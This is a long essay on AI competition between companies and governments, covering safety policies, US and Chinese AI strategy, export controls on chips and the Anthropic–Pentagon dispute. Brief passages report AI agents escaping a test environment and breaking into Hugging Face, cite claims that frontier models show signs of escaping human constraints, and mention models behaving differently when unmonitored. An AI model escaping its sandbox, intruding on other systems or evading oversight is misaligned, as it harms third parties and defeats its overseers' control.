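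Other companies have been less keen on binding rules than their public statements suggest. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes New York legislator Alex Bores accusing technology companies of asking for one thing and paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that no government yet requires, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. A company may want to be careful and still prefer to decide for itself what precautions to take.

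### Reputation and dissent

A public failure can slow a company for a while. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, but it still released its best product, GPT-6 Astra, within weeks.

Staff at AI companies know more than the public does, and some have begun to say publicly what they think. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed in his job but publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

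It is hard to tell what Coxon's resignation achieved. Within days, Amodei called for pacing, the deliberate slowing of progress at the frontier, and the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. But the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed people, and executives may have been planning to speak anyway. About ten weeks later, Anthropic completed the largest share offering in history, so any worry over what its own researchers had said did not keep investors away. Resignations might work better if many people left at once, because a company can replace one researcher far more easily than a whole team.

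### What unusual ownership can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two further protections. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't replace the managers for putting safety ahead of profit.

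This arrangement allows Anthropic's leaders to slow down but doesn't require them to, so whether they do depends on their judgment. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, so other people it might harm can't. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

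Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's legal duty to humanity might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. The first day's trading showed little sign of this, although nobody knows what the price would have been without the duty. Investors may not expect the duty to cost them much.

### Can competition reward safety?

Some people in the industry hope for a "race to the top." If customers prefer safer models, the company that makes them will win business, its rivals will have to copy it, and standards will rise without any law. Something like this happened with a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, which safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop. The method later made ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use, and every major developer now trains its models in a similar way.

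The argument depends on buyers being able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Buyers can notice faults that show up in daily use, but they can't identify a model that behaves well in every ordinary task yet would help a patient attacker design a virus, or one that behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem with used cars in 1970. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for a good one, and sellers of good cars leave the market. A developer that spends an extra $100 million on making a model harder to misuse may likewise find that no customer will pay for it.

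Better information would solve only part of the problem, because many buyers wouldn't be the people harmed. A bank has good reason to care whether its coding assistant leaks account details, but little financial reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger build a weapon, so even a perfectly informed bank might choose a cheaper, less safe model.

Mowshowitz found Anthropic struggling relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, which is rough evidence that buyers do not punish unsafe conduct. If they did, OpenAI should have lost ground after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful company, should have gained. This is only one quarter, and Anthropic's models were disappointing at the time, so some customers may have cared about the break-in but cared more about quality.

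Independent testing could make competition work better. Airline passengers can't inspect an engine, but they don't need to because regulators certify aircraft and everyone hears about crashes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main published safety policy, provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. If other developers published similar reports, large customers could at least compare them. But a law or an insurer would probably still have to give those customers a reason to care about harm to other people.

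### When mission and money conflict

AI companies may have motives besides profit. Some of their founders talked about the dangers of AI long before they had products, and some of their employees think the technology they are building could kill them. The history of Anthropic's safety policy is the best evidence of how far such beliefs survive competition.

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, when investors valued the company at around $4 billion. The company said it would pause development if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Employees reportedly told one critic that the policy "binds them to a mast," as Odysseus had his sailors do so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. But according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the original text already let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers refused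 to match them. In October 2024 the company replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes its replacement as a set of goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself on. Competitors were part of the reason. Askayo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* that the company now said some future safeguards might be difficult or impossible unless the whole industry acted together. The July 2026 version has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors." Mowshowitz similarly interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but won't slow frontier development unless others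 do too.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. It added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to disclose any such adjustment publicly and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Both companies' caution therefore depends partly on how careful their rivals are.

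Critics think financial incentives led Anthropic to weaken its safety policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that the company's valuation was higher each time it did so. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the valuation rose so steeply that almost anything Anthropic did after 2023 happened at a higher one. Someone who cared only about safety might also have dropped the pause commitment, believing that stopping alone would let less careful companies take the lead. But this defense would excuse almost any retreat from safety commitments as long as a competitor remained.

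A company's attitude to rules that bind everyone reveals more about its motives, because such rules don't make it fall behind its competitors. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose safety information, and it now calls for a legal power to block releases, including its own. A company that cared only about profit would have less reason to ask for that, though it might if it expected to pass any required tests more easily than its rivals.

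Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that safety concerns would delay the company's share offering. The delay could cost OpenAI money, given how much Anthropic raised two months later. But OpenAI can delay the offering and still train its next model as fast as before.

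## What drives and restrains governments, and how they differ from companies

Washington and Beijing don't sell AI, so they don't lose customers when a better model appears. Their goals are harder to measure than revenue, and security usually comes first. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want AI that can find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, help commanders choose targets and read more intercepted messages than their analysts could. They also want to be sure that no hostile state is getting better at these tasks than they are.

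In Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a podcast interview, Kahl lists defending the homeland first among American interests. He mentions malware that China has planted in American infrastructure, probably to cut power in a war, as well as China's nuclear build-up and its claims in the seas around Taiwan and Japan. These disputes, none of which AI caused, help explain why American officials worry more about a strong Chinese model than they would about an equally strong French one.

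Governments want growth partly because they tax it. America's economy is roughly $30 trillion. If AI made an economy of that size 10% larger, a government that collected 17% of output in tax would have about $500 billion more to spend each year. Leaders also want to stay in power. An American president would like new factories and jobs to appear before the next election. The Chinese Communist Party doesn't have to win elections, but it has to prevent the unrest that mass unemployment could cause.

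Prestige matters too, though nobody can quantify it. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* attributes the space race to national pride as well as security, and notes that reaching orbit or landing on the Moon gave the public a clear moment of success. Without such a moment in AI, prestige may depend on rankings that change every few weeks.

Several of these aims also restrain governments. If an AI-assisted attack shuts down a city's water supply, the company that built the model may face a lawsuit, but the government has to restore the supply. It would also have to deal with mass unemployment, or an AI system that nobody could control, long after the company responsible had closed.

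### Why a rival's gain can count as a loss

Kahl describes competition with China as "jockeying for relative advantage." A country makes a relative gain when its position improves compared with a rival's. If both countries' economies grow by 3%, each is richer but neither has made a relative gain.

In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about how much this matters to states. Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean that no authority above states can enforce their agreements or rescue them from attack. A trading partner may become an enemy and spend its profits on weapons. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) argued that liberal scholars, who were more hopeful about cooperation, had misunderstood this problem by concentrating on the fear that a partner would cheat. Grieco thought states also worry that a partner will keep its word and gain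 more from the deal than they do. Four years later, Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, supposed that the article must already be among the most cited in the field.

Realists sometimes write the idea as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains from a deal, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the gap between the two gains. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Suppose an agreement on AI services would earn country A $100 billion and country B $150 billion. If k is 0, A cares only about its own gain and values the deal at $100 billion. If k is 1, the $50 billion gap halves the deal's value to A. If k is 3, A values the deal at minus $50 billion and turns down $100 billion to stop B from getting $150 billion. B could save the agreement by giving A $25 billion, leaving each with $125 billion. Realists accept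 that states sometimes make such balanced bargains, but expect them to be difficult.

Companies, like states, care about their rivals' gains, since one company's market share comes at the expense of another's. But companies and states differ in how the winner can use its advantage. If OpenAI earned ten times as much as Anthropic, it could outbid Anthropic for chips and researchers, but it couldn't seize Anthropic's data centers, because the police and courts would stop it. A state that falls far behind a hostile neighbor has no court to protect it.

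Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, not because of their preferences. The states in his model want only to do well for themselves. If the losses from fighting would be small enough, a state that gains more can use its advantage to attack, so the other has to care about the gap. If the losses would be too great, the same two states can cooperate.

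A war between the United States and China could be ruinous for both, since both have nuclear weapons, so on Powell's reasoning neither should mind much if the other earns a little more from trade in soybeans. AI would be different if a lead in it made it less dangerous to use force, for example by letting one side find the other's nuclear submarines or disable its command networks before it could respond. Nobody knows whether AI will do this. The case for treating the other country's progress as a loss therefore depends largely on a forecast that AI will make it less dangerous to use force.

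Snidal (1991) made part of the liberal reply in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*. He accepted that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but argued that it matters much less when there are more. If ten countries trade with one another, one that refuses every deal in which its partner gains slightly more will fall behind the nine that keep trading, so it does better to accept the small disadvantages. Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case instead of answering it, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains.

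Snidal's reply applies well to the middle powers, which have many partners and can buy AI from several suppliers. It applies less well to the United States and China, because even Snidal expects trouble when only two countries compete.

What the states are dividing also matters. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point (2024)*, a blog post, uses the example of a settlement between India and China to argue that when two states divide a good, what each gets is always relative. A lead in AI is relative in this way, because one country can be four months ahead only if the other is four months behind, whereas patients in both countries can take a new cancer drug.

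### The American plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes both aims that only one country can achieve and aims that many can share. In the preface, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance," which only one country can have at a time. The introduction promises new drugs, new materials and the decipherment of ancient scrolls, none of which requires anyone else to lose. Global standards fall in between. The White House expects the country with the largest AI industry to set them, and to gain economically and militarily. Other countries can benefit from a common standard, but the one that writes it has an advantage.

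The military measures mostly concern how the United States stands relative to its rivals. Under the plan, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must keep comparing how much the United States, its competitors and its adversaries use AI for national security, and adjust their programs accordingly. The plan also calls for intelligence on foreign frontier projects. The Pentagon is to negotiate agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency. In a major war, some of the chips that companies use to compete with one another could go to the armed forces.

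Other passages read as though the White House wrote them for voters. It calls its policy "worker-first" and says AI will complement Americans' work, not replace it. But it also wants to pay for rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI. It expects data centers to create well-paid work for electricians and other tradespeople, and wants some of them to start training while still in school.

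The plan does include precautions. Government testers are to work with developers to find out whether frontier models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The plan also supports research into how models work and how people can control them. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and the plan says such unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The White House thus wanted safer AI partly so that the armed forces could use more of it. The plan doesn't discuss the possibility that AI might escape human control, and the closest it comes is a promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks."

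American policy has moved since then. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump said in November 2026, after meeting Xi Jinping, that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though he gave little detail.

### China's program to spread AI

China's main civilian program, by contrast, emphasizes widespread use of AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) a month after the American plan. The program aims for smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The goal for 2035 is a fully "intelligent economy." The program covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation.

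Economic growth is the most prominent aim. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for carrying out the AI Plus initiative in full (People's Daily Online, *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy*, 2026). In November 2026, officials from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, told reporters that wider use of AI would create new sources of growth (China Daily, *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026).

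The State Council is also concerned with order, and wants AI to give early warning of threats to public security and to help supervise online activity and protect national security. It tells officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to steer investment toward fields that will create jobs. Like the White House, it hopes AI will raise productivity without causing unemployment.

Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that, by the NDRC's latest figure, AI penetration in key industries has passed 80%. China's 2027 target is for devices and agents, not industries, so this figure doesn't show that the target has already been met. It is also unclear what an industry has to do to count toward the 80%, and local officials whose superiors judge them on adoption have reason to count generously. The more than 30 national bases where companies can test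 AI applications are firmer evidence of effort.

China would have less reason to race if these were its only aims, since being first matters little for productivity. But the State Council also promises support for better AI chips, very large computing clusters and new model designs. Brookings describes China as competing on efficiency and adoption, but attributes this partly to the American controls that keep China from getting the best chips. A country that is behind at the frontier has good reason to prefer contests it might win, so China's priorities could change if it caught up.

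Comparing the two documents also makes China look more peaceful than it may be. The American plan covers the armed forces, but the Chinese document comes from the State Council, the civilian cabinet. China's army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission instead, so we shouldn't expect the document to reveal military plans. The contrast between American invention and Chinese adoption isn't complete either, since the White House also complained that large American organizations were too slow to use AI and called for a "try-first" culture.

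### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, suggests that some people in the Party take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. In *How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote on November 16 that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion," in which AI quickly makes itself more capable, AI could develop goals that don't match human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website republished the passage eleven days later in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026).

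It is unclear how closely this reflects government policy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but jacquesthibs cautions that some may take it as the journal's own view. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had already reported in September that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same risks that worried researchers at Anthropic.

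Qing Yuan devotes one sentence of a long essay to the warning about survival and more space to the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan also criticizes unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and argues that no country can manage AI's dangers alone. This last point may well be true, and it supports China's long-standing demand that the United States lift its controls.

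The remedies are milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control at all times, but also wants industry to have reasonable room to experiment. Qing Yuan proposes that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on these would not slow a frontier developer. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai hopes its next model will be "fully self-training," which sounds like an early step toward the explosion the essay describes.

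Even so, fear of losing control could restrain Beijing. The Party tries to prevent any organization in China from becoming powerful enough to challenge it. An AI system that ignored instructions would threaten the Party directly, even if it was Chinese and better than any American system.

### A government is not one mind

Different parts of a government often want different things, so "Washington wants" is a convenient shorthand. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, a 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis, popularized the saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit, meaning that their views depend on the office they hold. A general responsible for winning a war and an official responsible for unemployment benefits can disagree about whether the same AI model has arrived too soon.

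The American plan spreads its tasks over many agencies. The Labor Department would retrain workers, the Energy Department would help test models, and the Commerce Department would both promote exports of American AI and stop advanced chips from reaching adversaries. A Commerce official who approves a sale to a doubtful customer increases exports but may also help an adversary get chips. Agencies also duplicate one another's work. Scott found that five of them, including the National Institutes of Health and the Agriculture Department, had started overlapping pilot projects on trustworthy AI in one fiscal year.

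The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude to help choose targets in Iran, yet also listed the company as a supply-chain risk. In the Chinese commentary *From technological change to global governance*, Zhou (2026) interprets this as a deep contradiction within the American government over who controls AI.

The American system limits what a president can do alone. Congress controls spending and writes federal law, courts can strike down executive orders, and states pass their own laws. The White House wanted fewer state rules on AI, but its plan could only recommend that agencies consider those rules when awarding federal money.

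Power is more concentrated in China, but Beijing still relies on others to carry out its plans. The State Council addressed its AI program to every province and ministry, and local governments have adapted it to their own strengths. Xinhua reports that Chongqing, a city of more than 30 million people, has its own five-year AI plan that emphasizes robots and industrial agents. In the same article, a Chinese economist warned against rushing AI into schools, hospitals and government offices just to follow fashion. The warning suggests that Beijing's difficulty may be too much local enthusiasm for AI.

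### Companies and governments compared

| | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Revenue, market share and sometimes a founder's mission | Security, growth, domestic order, prestige and staying in power |
| **Whose losses count** | Its owners' losses, and those of customers who might leave | Mainly its own citizens' losses, especially if they can vote it out or cause unrest |
| **What defeat means** | A lower share price, a takeover or bankruptcy | Less influence and more dependence on others, with conquest as the extreme case |
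| **Time horizon** | From the next release to the end of its computing contracts | From the next election to the end of a five-year plan or beyond |
| **Powers** | It can hire, build, set prices and release models | It can tax, legislate, spy, seize property and use force |
| **Openness** | It publishes prices, some test results and, if listed, its accounts | It publishes laws and many budgets but keeps much military work secret |
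| **Who can stop it** | Its board, investors, courts and its own government | At home, voters, legislatures, courts or party leaders. Abroad, nobody without pressure or force |

Companies sometimes plan further ahead than governments. Anthropic's spending plans run past the end of 2030, nearly two years after President Trump's term ends. China's targets run to 2035, but the local officials who have to meet them may change posts long before then.

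People also tend to exaggerate what defeat would mean for a state. The United States overtook Britain in industry around the end of the 19th century and later at sea, and Britain survived. It helped that the United States was friendly. Researchers who model races mathematically use "enmity" to mean how much worse a competitor considers a rival's safe victory than its own. Britain's enmity toward the United States was low. Washington's enmity toward Beijing is much higher, and Beijing's toward Washington probably is too. OpenAI and Anthropic also dislike losing to each other, but neither expects the other to use force against it.

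Governments have powers that companies lack, so they have more ways to respond to falling behind. A company that is losing can cut its prices or release a model early. A government can also restrict a rival's supplies, steal its designs or threaten war, so a contest between governments can do harm even if the AI itself is safe.

### A worked gamble

Whether releasing a powerful model seems worth the risk can depend on whose losses count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release has a 90% chance of gaining $0.5 trillion and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $20 trillion. The company that built the model is worth $1 trillion, and because of limited liability its owners can't lose more than that. Its home state would suffer $5 trillion of the damage, and other countries the rest.

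The expected result is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. For the company, this is 0.9 × $0.5 trillion − 0.1 × $1 trillion, or a gain of $0.35 trillion. The table gives the same calculation for the state and the world, and the highest chance of disaster at which each would still break even.

| | Gain if all goes well | Loss in a disaster | Expected result | Break-even chance of disaster |
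|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | $0.5 trillion | $1 trillion | +$0.35 trillion | 33% |
| **State** | $0.5 trillion | $5 trillion | −$0.05 trillion | 9% |
| **World** | $0.5 trillion | $20 trillion | −$1.55 trillion | 2.4% |

On their own calculations, the company should release the model and the state should stop it. The state is more careful because it counts five times as much of the damage as the company does, but it still ignores three quarters of the damage. If the chance of disaster were 5%, the state would approve the release, although the world as a whole would still expect to lose.

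Suppose there is also a rival state, which would certainly take the lead if the first state held the model back and certainly would not if it released the model. Holding back used to involve no loss, but now the state must accept whatever harm it expects from the rival's lead. The gamble of releasing the model has an expected loss of $0.05 trillion, so the state takes it if it values that harm at any more than this. The threshold is only $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, and officials who talk about an existential struggle must have a far larger figure in mind.

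The state will take much greater risks if it would pay more to keep the rival from leading. If it would pay $1 trillion, it will accept a 27% chance of disaster. At about $1.3 trillion it will accept 33%, the same as the company. The world still expects to lose $1.55 trillion if one country's gain from leading equals the other's loss, because the two cancel out.

The example gives all three the same gain, but customers and patients would also benefit from a powerful model. If their benefits brought the world's total gain to more than about $2.2 trillion, the gamble would be worthwhile for the world too, and a cautious state would be wrong to forbid it. The example also assumes a known 10% chance of disaster. In practice nobody would know the chance, and the people who most wanted to release the model would probably underestimate it. Averages also suit losses that the world can recover from,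 but are a poor guide to a disaster that might kill everyone, which has no sensible price in dollars.

The rival might take a similar gamble. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19%, and each state would suffer some of the damage from a disaster the other caused. Each state therefore has a reason to want both to hold back, but holding back alone is no more attractive than before.

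The example also treats the state as the decision-maker. In practice a few officials decide, and they bear only a tiny part of the $5 trillion. A president may lose an election after approving a release that leads to disaster, or after forbidding it and then seeing China take the lead. Voters can see a lost lead more easily than a disaster that never happened.

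## Where governments and their own companies want different things

A company and its government can have different aims for years without anyone noticing, as long as the same actions serve both. The best evidence that the company race and the state race are separate therefore comes from cases where those aims conflict. Governments have recently clashed with their own companies over American chip sales to China, China's preference for Chinese chips, and what the US armed forces may do with Anthropic's models.

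### Nvidia and the Chinese market

Nvidia wants to sell chips to anyone who can pay, including Chinese companies. American security officials want to keep those companies from getting enough computing power to train frontier models, which could help China's military as well as its economy. American policy has gone back and forth between these two positions.

The Biden administration kept extending the controls first imposed in October 2022, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025, just before leaving office, the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and put new controls on some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

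That December, President Trump went further and let Nvidia sell the H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. According to Kahl, the reasoning was that "good enough" chips would earn American companies money and strengthen American technical standards without endangering the American lead. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had opposed the controls for years and called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country." According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them.

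In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full price, the government's share was about $600 million. But on November 17 Colette Kress, the acting chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, and she left them out of its forecast.

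Two days earlier, the Commerce Department had released a rule about chips outside China, which Chinese companies can rent and use over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data center. Under the rule, in force since November 19, exporters need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 H200s, and linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American.

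The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-center revenue next year. Direct sales to Chinese companies at the third-quarter rate would have come to less than $10 billion a year, so the chips those companies could use abroad probably mattered much more to Nvidia than the ones it could ship to them. Kress told investors that total revenue wouldn't suffer, because other customers are waiting for newer chips, so losing the argument over the rule should do Nvidia little financial harm while chips are this scarce.

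Nvidia and its allies won in 2025 by persuading the president. Officials who wanted tighter controls won in November 2026, and they could require a license without Nvidia's agreement. The company's board has since set up a committee to oversee export controls and national security policy.

Companies disagreed with one another, however, and so did officials. *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (Axios) reports that Anthropic argued for stricter export controls in May 2026. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. His bureau then issued the November rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.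 A Council on Foreign Relations fellow said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written.

### Chinese chips for Chinese companies

So few H200s reached China partly because Beijing turned most of them away. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better chips from Nvidia. Every H200 that ByteDance buys is a sale Huawei loses, and Washington can cut off the supply at any time, as the past year has shown.

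If ByteDance trains on slower Chinese chips, it alone is slowed down, while its rivals share the benefit of a stronger Chinese chip industry. Each developer therefore does best if it buys Nvidia chips and the others buy Chinese ones, so Beijing can't leave the choice to them.

Beijing's power lies in controlling what crosses the border. By August 2026 it was admitting some H200s under case-by-case import licenses (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland. They could go to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*).

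Chinese companies got around both governments by using chips abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. That is probably an overstatement, since Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips alone. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, thinks the training may have taken place in data centers outside China. Beijing thus got its way on imports but not on the chips its companies rented abroad. If Washington enforces its new rule, it will close that route and push Chinese developers toward the domestic chips Beijing wanted them to use.

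Beijing may also restrict what its companies export. On October 16, 2026, it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Chinese developers want foreign users, who bring in revenue and make their models better known. The draft would only partly limit their access to those users. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it covers installing restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

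A foreign bank could therefore keep sending questions to servers in China, but a developer might need permission to install a restricted model in the bank's own data center. The list is still a draft, so neither side has prevailed. Even a simple license would let officials refuse, though, and a developer might have more trouble getting one for a model that the army wanted to keep to itself.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

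American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Seven months later, the Pentagon was trying to force the company out of military work. Both sides accept most of the facts as stated in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

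Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the company believed existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and it can't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

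Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over military decisions. On February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to lift its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the government to use and the second that the government needed it.

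Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defense. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue that July. The ban on business with contractors was a much bigger threat, because many large companies sell to the armed forces. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

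Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California it won on nearly every claim. On August 27 the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and that the company wasn't a supply-chain risk under a law about sabotage by adversaries. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. The judge also pointed out that on the morning after Hegseth formally labeled the company a risk, a Pentagon official had written "we are very close here" about a new contract.

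The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, ruled against Anthropic on September 25, by two votes to one. It applied a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever, and that Anthropic's good intentions make no difference. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

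On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its systems. It prevailed on this narrow question of whom it buys from through its power as a customer, a broad statute and judges' reluctance to overrule it during a war. But Hegseth originally wanted Claude without limits, and Anthropic kept the limits even though it lost the Pentagon as a customer. Other agencies kept working with the company. According to news reports that the California court cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model by April.

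### From different aims to separate races

The argument that these disputes reveal two races has three premises:

1. Companies and governments compete for different prizes.
2. They compete against different rivals.
3. When the prizes conflict, each side pursues its own.

If all three are true, companies aren't racing on behalf of their governments, even when both say they are.

Nvidia is the clearest example of the first premise, since it wanted to sell chips to the same customers that security officials wanted to cut off. But Nvidia is mainly a supplier to the companies that compete in AI. For the American companies that build frontier models, keeping chips from DeepSeek and Moonshot both weakens commercial rivals and protects the American lead. Anthropic's support for stricter controls could come from either motive, or from its concern about safety. The chip dispute is therefore better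 evidence about suppliers than about frontier companies.

The Pentagon dispute supports the second premise. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It gained ground on its closest rival, with little effect on America's position relative to China. Yet rival companies also share interests against the state, because the government can use a power it has used against one developer against others. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and several technology trade associations filed their own.

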